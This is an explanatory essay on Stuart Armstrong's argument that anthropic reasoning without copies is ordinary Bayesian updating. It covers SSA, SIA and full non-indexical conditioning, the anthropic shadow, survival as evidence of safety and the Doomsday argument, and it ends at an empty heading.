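# Stuart Armstrong's "Anthropics is pretty normal": when reasoning from our own existence is ordinary probability

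## The post and the theories it compares

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists and observes it. In the simplest and undisputed case, observers find themselves on a habitable planet, however rare such planets are, because nobody comes into being on a planet that cannot support life. The physicist Brandon Carter gave the idea its modern form in 1974 as the anthropic principle. Cosmologists and philosophers have since used it to argue about how common life is and how soon humanity may die out, but they have never agreed on the method. There are several rival rules for turning "I exist" into a probability, and in some thought experiments they give different numbers.

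Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had worked on these rules at Oxford, argued in a 17 January 2019 post on the discussion forum LessWrong that most of the difficulty is imaginary. He held that if we set aside exact copies of a person, simulations and infinite universes, our own existence is evidence like any other. The rival rules then give almost the same answers.

Armstrong argues that it is a mistake to think surviving past dangers tells us nothing about how large the risks were. The reasoning he rejects is that if the Cold War had ended in a nuclear war that killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice, so survivors see survival whether the risk was large or small. He compares this to a parody in which someone who lost the lottery reasons that if they had won, no losing version of them would exist to observe the loss, so losing tells them nothing about the odds of winning. Nobody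 accepts the parody, and he claims that the two arguments have the same form.

The mistake is easy to make. In an earlier post, *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong recalled putting the Cold War question to seven people at or around EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Five got it wrong, and he admitted that he had only realized the answer himself a few months before. This was a small, informal sample, but these were people who think about extinction as a hobby or for work. A proof of a few lines, using Bayes' theorem, shows that survival does count as evidence.

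### Bayesian updating

Two jars look alike. One holds eight red marbles and two blue, and the other holds four red and six blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a jar, then draws a marble from it without looking. The marble is red. Which jar did it come from?

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, here 1/2 for each jar. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true: 0.8 for the jar with eight reds, 0.4 for the other. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and divides by the total:

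P(eight-red jar | red) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

The calculation is even shorter with odds. Multiplying the jars' starting odds of 1:1 by the likelihood ratio of 2:1 gives 2:1. Putting the marble back and drawing red again makes the odds 4:1. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds.

It also matters how the evidence is obtained. Suppose a friend searches the chosen jar for a red marble and holds one up. Both jars contain red marbles, so the friend would have found one either way, and the odds stay at 1:1. The marble is the same as before, but one has to update on the event that revealed it, and that event is different.

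In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls Bayes' theorem completely unobjectionable and says the tricky part is the commitment that a prior exists at all. Much of the disagreement in anthropics is also about priors. People who agree about Bayes' theorem disagree about how probable each world, and each place within it, was before a person learned anything.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

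The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought into the literature in a 2000 paper. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, then put her to sleep again. If the coin landed heads, they do not wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

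The philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator variant has no drug and no Sunday. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates two identical people, one in room 1 and one in room 2, and the rooms look the same. Each is a *copy* of the other, meaning that neither can tell the other's experiences apart from their own. A person wakes in one of these rooms, knows the set-up, and wonders how the coin landed.

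Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, treats the two puzzles as versions of one problem and defines the two main rules for answering it. Both rules start from the *non-anthropic probability* of a world, the probability an outsider would give it before taking anyone's existence into account. For the coin, this is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), a person keeps the non-anthropic probability of every world they could be in, then treats themselves as a random member of their group within that world. The person in the incubator could be in either world, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The 1/2 probability of tails splits evenly between the two rooms, giving 1/4 for each.

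Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a person reasons as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers. There are three possible observers, one in the heads world and two in the tails world. Each world has a non-anthropic probability of 1/2, so the three observers get equal weight and the probability of heads is 1/3. In general, SIA weights each world by its non-anthropic probability times the number of people in it that one might be.

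| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after learning "this is room 1" | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row shows why the dispute has lasted. Under SSA, the total probability of being in room 1 is 3/4, of which heads contributes 1/2, so someone who reads a "1" on the door should raise the probability of heads to 2/3. Under SIA, the total is 2/3, of which heads contributes 1/3, so the answer is 1/2. Most people feel that the probability of heads should be 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 once the room is known, since room 1 gets an occupant either way, but Bayes' theorem does not allow both.

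Each camp has a decent argument. Halfers say that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking teaches her nothing. Thirders say that if the experiment is run a thousand times, about 500 runs land heads, with one awakening each, and about 500 land tails, with two each, so a third of all awakenings follow heads. Nobody disputes this count, but half of all *runs* are still heads runs, and the word "probability" does not settle whether to count runs or awakenings.

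The LessWrong wiki's entry *Self-Indication Assumption* points out that SIA weights the draw by each observer's probability of existing. A crowded world can therefore remain less likely than a sparse one if it was improbable enough to begin with. If the incubator's coin lands heads nine times in ten, the weights are 0.9 × 1 for heads and 0.1 × 2 for tails, so heads still has probability 9/11.

Bostrom used "SIA" for the narrower idea that one's existence favours worlds with more observers, to be added to SSA. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the two combined, which some writers call "SSA+SIA".

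### Reference classes and full non-indexical conditioning

The "group" in the definition of SSA is called the *reference class*, the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. In the incubator, the obvious reference class is the people the machine makes, but SSA doesn't require that choice, and the answer depends on it.

Suppose that the world also contains N people outside the experiment and that the class takes them in. On heads the class has N + 1 members, one of them in an incubator room, so the chance of finding oneself in such a room is 1/(N + 1). On tails it is 2/(N + 2). With the coin at even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

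P(heads | in a room) = (N + 2) / (3N + 4).

With nobody outside, SSA's probability of heads is 1/2, the halfer's answer. With ten people outside it is about 0.35, and it falls towards 1/3 as the number outside, N, grows. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, does the same calculation for a machine that makes 99 people on tails and finds the same shift towards SIA. SIA's answer is the same for every N, because SIA first multiplies each world's weight by the size of the class, N + 1 or N + 2. That factor cancels the same number in the denominator, leaving heads-to-tails odds of 1:2.

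Critics of SSA object that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) rejects the defence that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior. He writes that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect anyone's view of the facts. Armstrong gives a simpler example in *Anthropics made easy?*. According to the Doomsday argument, a random member of a class is unlikely to come very early in its history, so the class probably won't have a vast number of future members. A man who reasons this way about males will expect men to die out sooner than women, while a woman who reasons this way about females will expect the opposite.

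Neal's own rule, *full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC), does not use a reference class. Under this rule, a person updates on everything they know, including every memory, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories and experiences exists". The rule leaves out the "indexical" fact that they are that someone. Neal reasons that including extra detail does no harm. For example, tomorrow's weather does not depend on the name of a person's kindergarten teacher, so including the name does not change the forecast.

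In the incubator, however, the detail does matter. Suppose each newly created person watches a series of random coin flips, separate from the machine's own toss. Before the first flip, the two people in the tails world have had identical experiences, and someone with those experiences is certain to exist in both worlds, so FNC gives a probability of 1/2 that the machine's toss landed heads. After one flip, say a head, the chance that someone has seen a head is 1/2 in the heads world and 3/4 in the tails world, so FNC gives 2/5. After ten flips it gives slightly more than 1/3, because someone is nearly twice as likely to have seen any particular long sequence when there are two people as when there is one.

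Neal is content with this. Real people have so many memories that their probability is always close to 1/3, which he thinks is the right answer to Sleeping Beauty anyway. Armstrong calls the rule inconsistent, and he is right on this narrow point. A person who has seen no flips knows that one flip will move their probability from 1/2 to 2/5 whichever way it lands, and people should not be able to predict the direction in which their own probabilities will move.

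### The five claims and the recipe

The post weighs these three theories, SIA, SSA and FNC, against one another. It defends five claims:

1. The common understanding of anthropic reasoning, on which survival teaches nothing about past risk, is wrong.
2. The error has interesting causes.
3. Anthropic updating is the same as ordinary updating, so that humanity's survival is evidence of a safer world than people had thought.
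4. Full anthropic reasoning is, in most cases, normal and easy.
5. It does not require a special class of "observers".

The fifth claim addresses the problem with reference classes. Armstrong includes in his class only agents whose experiences are indistinguishable from one's own, so there is no need to decide whether an ape or an unborn descendant counts as an observer.

For readers who want to use anthropic reasoning without studying it, the post ends in a recipe of four steps:

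1. Assume a *medium-sized universe*, Armstrong's term for one larger than the universe we can observe but in which one would still expect to find only a single copy of oneself.
2. Check, or assume, that nobody is making duplicates or running simulations.
3. Take a prior over possible universes and update it on the fact that one exists.
4. Update on any other information, remembering that the evidence is the fact that one *saw* it.

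Step 3 repeats the jar calculation. If a theory has prior probability p and gives a person probability q of existing, its new weight is p × q, and one then rescales the weights to add up to one. Step 4 applies the lesson of the friend who went looking for a red marble. The early steps matter most, because once they exclude copies, an argument about the size of the universe makes the three theories agree. They also exclude the incubator case, which depends on copies, so the recipe doesn't settle whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

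### The post among Armstrong's other writings

Armstrong had earlier taken a more radical approach. His 2011 paper, revised in 2017, presents anthropic decision theory (ADT), a method for choosing the best action in cases like Sleeping Beauty without assigning anthropic probabilities. The 2019 post is about probabilities and mentions decision theory only in passing.

*Anthropics made easy?* came between the two. After the Cold War argument, it proposed a single rule for everything: start with a prior and update on the existence of a being such as oneself. A commenter noticed how close this was to FNC. Armstrong later inserted a note below the Cold War argument, saying that the rest of the post was obsolete and that one cannot avoid decision theory. The Cold War argument is the part that the 2019 post takes up again.

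By mid-January 2019 he had also changed his mind and accepted that anthropic probabilities exist. In a companion post, *Anthropic probabilities*, he says that each theory answers a different question. SIA gives the proportion of one's versions who live in a certain kind of universe. SSA gives the proportion of universes of that kind among those containing versions of oneself, and FNC gives the same proportion among universes containing exact copies of oneself. On this view, the halfer and the thirder are both right because they are answering different questions.

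Shorter guides followed, including *Anthropics over-simplified* (March 2020), which reduces the subject to two rules. The first is that the theories differ in their priors but never in their updates. The second is that anthropic reasoning doesn't change the relative probability of two hypotheses that predict the same population. For example, life might be rare because it needs freak conditions, or because disasters keep wiping out its beginnings. If both hypotheses leave Earth as the only inhabited planet within reach, our existence is not evidence for one over the other.

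In 2021 Armstrong favored SIA, at least for everyday use. He argues in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence* (2021) that without exact duplicates, SIA amounts to the update an outside observer would make on hearing that the person exists. In the introduction to his collected *Practical Guide to Anthropics*, he advises readers to use SIA if their questions involve no copies and nothing exotic. He means that they should forget its definition and update on their own existence in the conventional way.

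## Whether survival is evidence of safety

If our own existence is ordinary evidence, then our long survival should make us think extinction is less likely. Several catastrophe researchers have argued that our survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, or no evidence at all, because nobody could have been alive to observe a past in which we went extinct.

### The anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate how often natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes happen by counting past events. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this count cannot include an event that would have prevented us from evolving. The record can include larger disasters if they happened longer ago. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, our existence rules out a very large disaster in the last ten thousand years, a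 huge one in the last million, and a planet-destroying one at any time. The disasters missing from the record for this reason are the *anthropic shadow*. Ćirković and colleagues plotted known impact craters by size and age and found no large, recent ones. This fits their view, but we would also expect it if large impacts were simply rare.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with probability p of having happened and probability q that humanity survives it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it happened, given that we are here:

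P(catastrophe | we exist) = pq / (1 − p + pq).

If a catastrophe has probability p = 1/2 and humanity's chance of surviving it is q = 1/10, survivors would find it in their past with probability 1/11. The true probability is 5.5 times that, and the ratio grows without limit as q falls to zero. For events certain to kill everyone, "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

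Ćirković and colleagues applied this to a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays hit the Earth and Moon with far more energy than any collider could produce, and both bodies have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had lasted. Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same objection in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and looked for evidence that is not subject to it. If sterilizing events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they derived an upper limit of about one such event per billion years.

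### Turning the conditional round

We want to know how probable a dangerous world is, given that we survived. This differs from the probability that a catastrophe killed us, given that we survived, which Armstrong grants is zero whether the world was safe or dangerous. In the same way, a losing lottery ticket cannot have won, whatever the odds were.

His proof starts by assuming the opposite of what he believes. Suppose that survival leaves the probability of a safe world unchanged, so that P(safe | survived) = P(safe). Then by Bayes' theorem

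P(survived | safe) = P(safe | survived) × P(survived) / P(safe) = P(survived).

The same steps give P(survived | dangerous) = P(survived). People in the safe and dangerous worlds would then have had the same chance of surviving, which contradicts the meaning of "safe" and "dangerous". Survival shifts the odds of safety by the ratio of the two survival chances, so anyone who claims it is weaker evidence than that ratio implies has to change those chances.

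In an example from 2020, Armstrong imagines someone who enters a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War is stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, with a 75% chance. They come out in 2020 and find that there has been no war. The chance of this was 75% if the Cold War was stable and 25% if it was unstable, so the odds shift by a factor of three towards stability. If they started out thinking the two were equally likely, the probability of stability is now 75%, and the chance of war in another such period falls from 50% to 37.5%. If they started out thinking instability was nine times as likely as stability, they would still think it three times as likely. We may just have been lucky, and Armstrong thinks one reason people resist the update altogether is that they want to leave room for luck.

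He also has an example in which the observer's death is part of the set-up. A coin is equally likely to be fair, biased 3/4 towards heads, or biased 3/4 towards tails. Someone tosses it and covers it, you eat a slice of cake, and then you uncover the coin and see tails. The three coins had chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4 of landing tails, so their probabilities are now 1/3 for the fair coin, 1/6 for the heads-biased one and 1/2 for the tails-biased one. The probability of tails on the next toss is

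(1/3 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 3/4) = 7/12.

Now you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have contained poison, and you would have died before you could look. The probability of tails on the next toss is still 7/12, because "I survived the cake" carries the same information as "the coin landed tails". If 1,200 people go through this, 400 with each kind of coin, on average 600 survive: 200 with the fair coin, 100 with the heads-biased coin and 300 with the tails-biased one. If the survivors toss their coins again, about 350 of them get tails, and 350/600 is 7/12. The answer is also the same if there is no cake and the experimenters create you only when the coin lands tails.

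### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues also use Bayes' theorem, and their arithmetic is right, so one of the two sides must be misinterpreting its result. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas traces the mistake. His version of the model has one Earthling per generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability p, and life survives each eruption with probability q. Jack, the nth Earthling, knows q but not p. He studies the rocks and finds that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far.

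If Jack somehow knew p, he should expect f to be smaller than p, because histories with many eruptions seldom last long enough to include him. With p = 1/2 and q = 1/10 he should expect about 1/11, and this is the factor of 5.5. But Jack is in the reverse position: he knows f and wants p. The probability of any particular history with fn eruptions, none of them fatal, is

p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn) × q^(fn).

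The last factor, the chance that every eruption spared life, does not contain p, so it cannot favor one value of p over another. The other factors are the formula for a coin that lands heads fn times in n tosses, so if n is large, Jack should conclude that p is close to f.

The more general model in the 2010 paper has the same structure. In it, α is the chance of a disaster in each period, and β is the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that an observer exists and sees k disasters in N periods is proportional to α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k. If the priors are flat, as in the paper, the best estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2) however lethal the disasters are, which is also the best estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads after k heads in N tosses.

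Thomas describes this as two effects that cancel out. Jack's long past is evidence that p is low. Given that past, the eruptions he finds are evidence that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Thomas thinks defenders of the anthropic shadow count only the second effect, like a doctor who reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

If nobody could survive an eruption, Jack finds no eruptions, and zero is too low an estimate of their probability unless they are impossible. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, thinks this is the 2010 paper's real insight and that it has nothing to do with observers. If it has never rained somewhere, the past frequency of rain also underestimates the chance of rain. The remedy is to start with a prior and lower the probability as the dry spell goes on. We likewise conclude that heads is unlikely, though not impossible,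 for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row.

Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth, to show that Jack's dependence on survival does not matter. She can learn everything Jack knows about Earth's history and chances. The only remaining difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and neither fact bears on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill may infer that eruptions are rare, Jack may too. The most disputable step is Thomas's earlier assumption that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances even though those chances affect how many people ever live. He defends this as the normal way to treat chances but expects some readers to disagree.

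Thomas argues that some careful corrections for the anthropic shadow discard good evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom use an indirect method to limit disasters such as vacuum decay, a collapse of the quantum vacuum that would destroy everything nearby, to at most one per 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence. Thomas gets a tighter limit of one per 4.5 billion years by using the fact that none has happened here in 13.7 billion years.

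### What survivorship bias does require

Armstrong uses hedge funds to show where survivorship bias applies. The worst funds go bankrupt, so an investor sees mostly successful ones. The investor would be wrong to conclude that most funds succeed. They should update on the fact that the surviving funds are doing well, which they would expect even if most funds failed.

Likewise, seeing life all around us does not show that life is common in the universe, only that it is common on at least one planet. Armstrong compares three theories. The first gives every planet the same chance of life, the second doubles that chance for Earth-like planets, and the third doubles it again for Earth alone and leaves the rest of the universe almost empty. Our existence favors the third over the first by 4:1, even though the first predicts far more life. (The third might well start with a much lower prior.)

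How a sample was chosen matters, as it did with the friend who went looking for a red marble. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, since he would have found ten such people anyway. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence in its favor. Whether our survival is evidence of safety therefore depends on whether somebody was bound to be here to observe a record of survival, however dangerous the world was.

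### Objections from readers

Said Achmiz argued in the comments on *Anthropics made easy?* that our survival is not evidence of safety. He defined the evidence as "we observe that we have survived". Nobody can observe that they have not survived, so he gave this evidence a probability of 1 in both safe and dangerous worlds. Observing it therefore does not change the probability that our world is safe.

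Armstrong replied that Achmiz had the wrong alternative in mind, because the opposite of "we observe that we have survived" includes the case in which nobody observes anything, which is quite possible. He added that Achmiz's reasoning would undo probability theory in general. Suppose a nuclear war would have turned us into mutants instead of killing us. Unmutated people could never observe such a war, so by the same logic they could learn nothing from its absence, even though everyone would have survived the war.

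Another commenter answered with the example of a game show. Six contestants face a dangerous challenge that a third of them pass, and six face a safer one that half of them pass. On average, two pass the dangerous challenge and three pass the safer one. A winner who doesn't know which challenge they faced should give the safer one a probability of 3/5, up from 1/2. The proportion among the winners would be the same whether we interviewed the seven losers or ignored them, and even if the losers had died.

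The commenter also explained that survival is informative, but that people can update on it only once. People living after the Cold War already know that they survived, so their beliefs about the Cold War should already include that update. Achmiz's view is tempting because they have no further update to make.

A reader of the 2019 post objected that if "we survived" means "at least one observer similar to us survived", then, given enough planets with creatures like us, someone almost certainly survives in a dangerous universe too. Armstrong answered that "we" means the actual people now thinking about past risks. The reader accepted this after imagining a program run many times, each run ending at a random moment, and asking what could be inferred from within a run that is still going. The objection has more force for exact copies, since a person cannot tell which copy they are. This is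 one reason Armstrong confines his claim to universes where one expects no such copies.

For the same reason, Armstrong's claim does not cover the quantum version of the objection. One commenter argued that if reality constantly branches and consciousness continues in whichever branches survive, survival is certain and we learn nothing from it. Asked about stray planets that might hit the Earth, the commenter accepted that billions of years without a collision would be no evidence that collisions are rare. But the commenter added that most hazards also come in smaller sizes that people survive, so the scarcity of moderate asteroid strikes is still evidence about large ones. Armstrong said he was uncertain about many-worlds cases.

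Another reader objected that all of anthropics generalizes from one example. Since humanity has a single history, he thought it better to study plagues, asteroid strikes and other near misses until we see other civilizations fail. He is right that one history cannot settle much, as the 3:1 shift in the bunker shows. But he also allowed that if humanity has survived n close calls, each with survival probability p, and p^n is tiny, we might reconsider p, which is the update Armstrong recommends.

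### Whether SSA brings the shadow back

Jessica Taylor, writing on LessWrong, had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow but found that it does not, which suggests that Armstrong's result doesn't depend on choosing a convenient theory. In her model, a cold war either happens or does not, and the risk that a cold war ends in extinction is either 99% or 10%. All four combinations are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it if there is no extinction.

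Under SSA, the probability of the high risk starts at 50%. Under SIA, it starts at 43.6%, because worlds that end early contain fewer people. The observer then learns that a cold war has happened and that they were born after it. Two kinds of world remain: high-risk worlds, which had a 1% chance of surviving, and low-risk worlds, which had a 90% chance. Both contain two billion people, so under either theory the odds are 90:1 for the low risk, and the probability of the high risk falls to about 1.1%. SSA and SIA can give different probabilities only when the remaining worlds differ in population.

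Trammell gives an example in which they do differ. Suppose that the risk of extinction after the first of two periods is either 50% or zero, with equal probability, and that each period has one observer. SSA makes an observer in period 1 more pessimistic than SIA does, again through the Doomsday argument, because a larger share of all observers live in period 1 if the world tends to end early. Reaching period 2 is ordinary evidence of safety, just as a dry day is evidence against frequent rain. Under SSA, the observer also makes a second update, because the Doomsday argument loses its force as the observer learns how many people there are. Trammell then adds a second planet with the same level of risk, whose fate the observer does not know.

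| Probability that the risk is 50% | SSA, period 1 | SSA, period 2 | SIA, period 1 | SIA, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 60% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Two planets | 59% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

SSA and SIA reach the same final estimate when there is one planet, but with two, the total population is still uncertain in period 2 and SSA remains somewhat more pessimistic. This may be the best case for some kind of anthropic shadow, but it differs from the effect its defenders described. They thought survival should change our estimate less than other evidence does. Here, the SSA reasoner updates more than the SIA reasoner and ends up more pessimistic only because they started out more pessimistic.

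Trammell describes a theory in which the original argument works. One first picks a moment in history, then a world in which someone is alive at that moment, keeping the prior probabilities of the worlds. He doubts that anyone holds this theory. Toby Crisford, who had criticized the shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), also concluded that combining many inhabited planets with a strange reference class could technically rescue it.

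### Three roads

A more recent LessWrong essay tries to show that no sensible theory could treat death as a special kind of evidence. A traveller walks through a wood by one of two roads and later learns that one of them had a booby trap. The trap must have been on the other road, or the traveller would be dead. The same reasoning applies if a roadblock had closed one road, because the traveller got through. It also applies if someone had painted one road bright pink, because the traveller remembers no pink.

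The essay argues from timing that the three cases should be treated alike. The traveller sets out at 8:00 and would reach the trap, the block or the paint at 10:00. Death is not quite instant, so at 10:00 a traveller on either road is alive and knows which road is which. Nobody has died yet, so ordinary updating applies, and it gives the same result in all three cases. By noon the traveller on the safe road has learned nothing more about the roads, so there is no later point at which to apply a special correction for death.

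The argument also extends to events before one's own birth. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If he had failed, some people would still have been alive the next day and would have known that war had begun. By the roads argument, people who lived through the real 28 October should update on it in the ordinary way. Younger people can meet them, and by a theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann, two rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. So younger people should update in the same way, and so on back through earlier generations.

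The argument from living witnesses fails at the origin of life, because if life had never begun, nobody would have existed to see the failure. The essay fills the gap with an imaginary machine in orbit that records events whether or not life appears. It then replaces the machine with any physical trace that someone might one day recover, such as old light bent back towards Earth by a black hole. This step is much weaker than the one through living witnesses, because it makes our probabilities depend on what a record would show when that record may not exist.

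Armstrong says his argument probably depends most on the assumption that people should update in the same way in the deadly and harmless versions of a situation. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reject this assumption, but then details of a death that never happened could change how dangerous a survivor should think the world is today. For example, suppose a traveller survives a road that might have had a deadly trap on it, and an investigator later finds that the trap would have been visible from the last bend. A doomed traveller would then have had a moment to notice it, and that alone could change the survivor's estimate of the danger. New research on how long neurons keep working in an explosion could do the same.

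## When the rival theories give the same answer

Survival is ordinary evidence as long as there is only one of you. To apply this argument to the real world, Armstrong needs a reason to think that we have no exact copies nearby, and he points to how much information goes into a person.

### Why copies should be rare

In the 2019 post, Armstrong assumes the brain processes about 50 bits a second. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so after one second a person could have had any of 2^50 different experiences. He imagines filling the Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe, with identical people. If they had about ten seconds to diverge, he writes, we would not expect to find two who were still identical.

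His figures are very nearly right. The Hubble volume is about 10^79 cubic metres, enough room for about 10^80 people, or 2^266. Ten seconds allow 2^500 different experiences, so the chance that any particular person still has a copy is about one in 10^70. Making sure that no two people match anywhere takes slightly longer, 10.6 seconds, because 2^266 people form about 2^531 pairs.

Armstrong gives a lifetime total of 2.2 billion bits. This looks like a slip, since 2.2 billion is the number of seconds in 70 years. At 50 bits a second, the total is about 110 billion bits, which strengthens his argument. He admits that much of this information is redundant. But even if only one bit in a thousand counts, a universe would need about 2^110,000,000 people, a number with 33 million digits, before you should expect it to contain a copy of you. A medium-sized universe can therefore be far larger than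 the observable universe.

A commenter objected that Armstrong's calculation undercounts copies, because two people who forget everything that set them apart become copies again. This is true, but remembering a few hundred bits is enough to make someone unique in the Hubble volume, and a short paragraph of English holds about that much. Forgetting matters more in cases like Sleeping Beauty, where the drug erases the only difference between Monday and Tuesday.

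### How the theories come to agree

Suppose a world has non-anthropic probability p. The table shows the weight each rule gives that world before rescaling, depending on how many people in it have exactly your experiences. The last row adds a broad version of SSA for comparison.

| | No such person | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0 | p | 2p |
| SSA, exact copies only | 0 | p | p |
| FNC | 0 | p | p |
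| SSA, all N humans | 0 | p/N | 2p/N |

If no world contains more than one of you, the first three rules give the same answer. Each eliminates the worlds without you and rescales the probabilities of the others, which gives P(world | I exist), the ordinary conditional probability.

Under most theories, your existence is a matter of chance. If there are N places where you might have arisen, each with a tiny probability ε, SIA multiplies the theory's prior by the expected number of copies of you, Nε. FNC multiplies it by the probability of at least one copy, 1 − (1 − ε)^N. When Nε is small, the relative difference between the two factors is about Nε/2, which is far too small to notice if Nε is one in 10^70.

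Neal had derived the agreement between SIA and FNC in 2006, under much the same restriction. He set aside universes so large that they probably contain two observers with the same memories, because he thought extreme thought experiments often produce spurious paradoxes.

As with the coin flips in the incubator, the agreement depends on including enough detail about the person. In one of Neal's examples, an experimenter recruits you along with an unknown number of other people, and you start out thinking every total from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Since you were more likely to be recruited for a large experiment, 20 subjects should now seem 20 times as likely as one. If you toss a coin three times and update only on "somebody recorded heads, tails, tails", the ratio is only 7.4. If you also include your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, the ratio rises to 20.

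### Broad reference classes and the Doomsday argument

SSA with a broad reference class is the exception, because it divides each world's weight by its population. This produces the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to Carter. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to end after 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and that you are about the 60 billionth. The chance that a random human has that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if humanity ends early, and 1 in 200 trillion if it ends late. Your birth rank therefore shifts the odds from even to 1,000:1 in favour of early extinction.

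Under SIA, the longer history starts out 1,000 times as likely, which exactly cancels the shift. The narrow reference class produces no shift, because both histories contain the same first 60 billion people, including you.

In *The questions and classes of SSA*, Armstrong grants that broad classes can be useful. In decision theory we may want the class of agents who will reach the same decision as us, and in ethics the class of those whose preferences count. He thinks classes have a simpler purpose in probability, which is that if all you know is that you belong to a class, you should expect to be typical of it. People who know their birth rank know more than that they are human. The class of your exact copies is the only one for which membership is always all you know. This class changes as copies start to have different experiences, which makes SSA inconsistent over time in the same way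 as FNC, but this causes no problems when there are no copies.

Neal has a test that rules out many classes of intermediate size. Suppose one theory says there is one human and one Martian, and an equally plausible theory says there are ten humans and one Martian. In both, the Martian has one human friend. If the friend uses the class of humans, she favors the first theory by 10:1, because under the second only one human in ten has a Martian friend. If the Martian uses the class of Martians, he favors neither. They therefore disagree even though they have shared all their information. They would agree if both used a class that included them both, or if both used FNC.

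The best recent case for broad reference classes comes from astrobiology. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) multiply Neal's probability that someone with your exact memories exists by the probability of picking you at random from everyone in the class. The second factor brings back the Doomsday argument, which they accept as modest evidence.

Brewer and colleagues answer the reference class problem by reasoning about shares of a population instead of headcounts. In their example, Alice has spent her life in a jail cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. She first treats every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States as equally likely. Her birthplace then raises the probability that Wales is the more populous country from 1/2 to 3/4. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America,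 her birthplace is evidence for a high British share of the total and a high Welsh share of Britain. They conclude that the choice of class makes no real difference, as long as the class is large enough to cover the question.

This works when a group's share is independent of its size, but in the Doomsday argument the two may be linked. Suppose the class also includes 10^18 aliens, whose number doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Your chance of being the person you are is then almost the same in both histories, and the odds of early extinction fall from 1,000:1 to about 1.0002:1. The appendix to Brewer and colleagues' paper allows for linked priors, but here the adjustment removes nearly all of the Doomsday effect. Neal had also noticed that if the class is all intelligent observers, the argument works only if other species share our uncertainty about when they will die out.

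In the essay with the three roads, Armstrong replies to the Doomsday argument with a rower who has gone 50 metres across a lake that could be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide. Anyone crossing any of these lakes has to pass the 50-metre mark, so being there is equally likely on all three and isn't evidence for any of them. The rower would therefore be wrong to reason that the lake is probably small because it would be unusual to be in the first 1% of the crossing, as they would be on either of the larger lakes.

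Defenders of the Doomsday argument can reply that the rower started from the shore. If a helicopter had dropped the rower at a random point on the crossing, finding the shore 50 metres behind would make the 200-metre lake about 98% likely. The dispute is therefore whether being born at a certain point in history is more like rowing there or being dropped there. Armstrong argues that it is more like rowing, because nothing picked us at random from all the humans who will ever live, and we already know roughly where in the sequence we are. I think this is the better view, but it does not follow from Bayes' theorem alone.

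### The Presumptuous Philosopher

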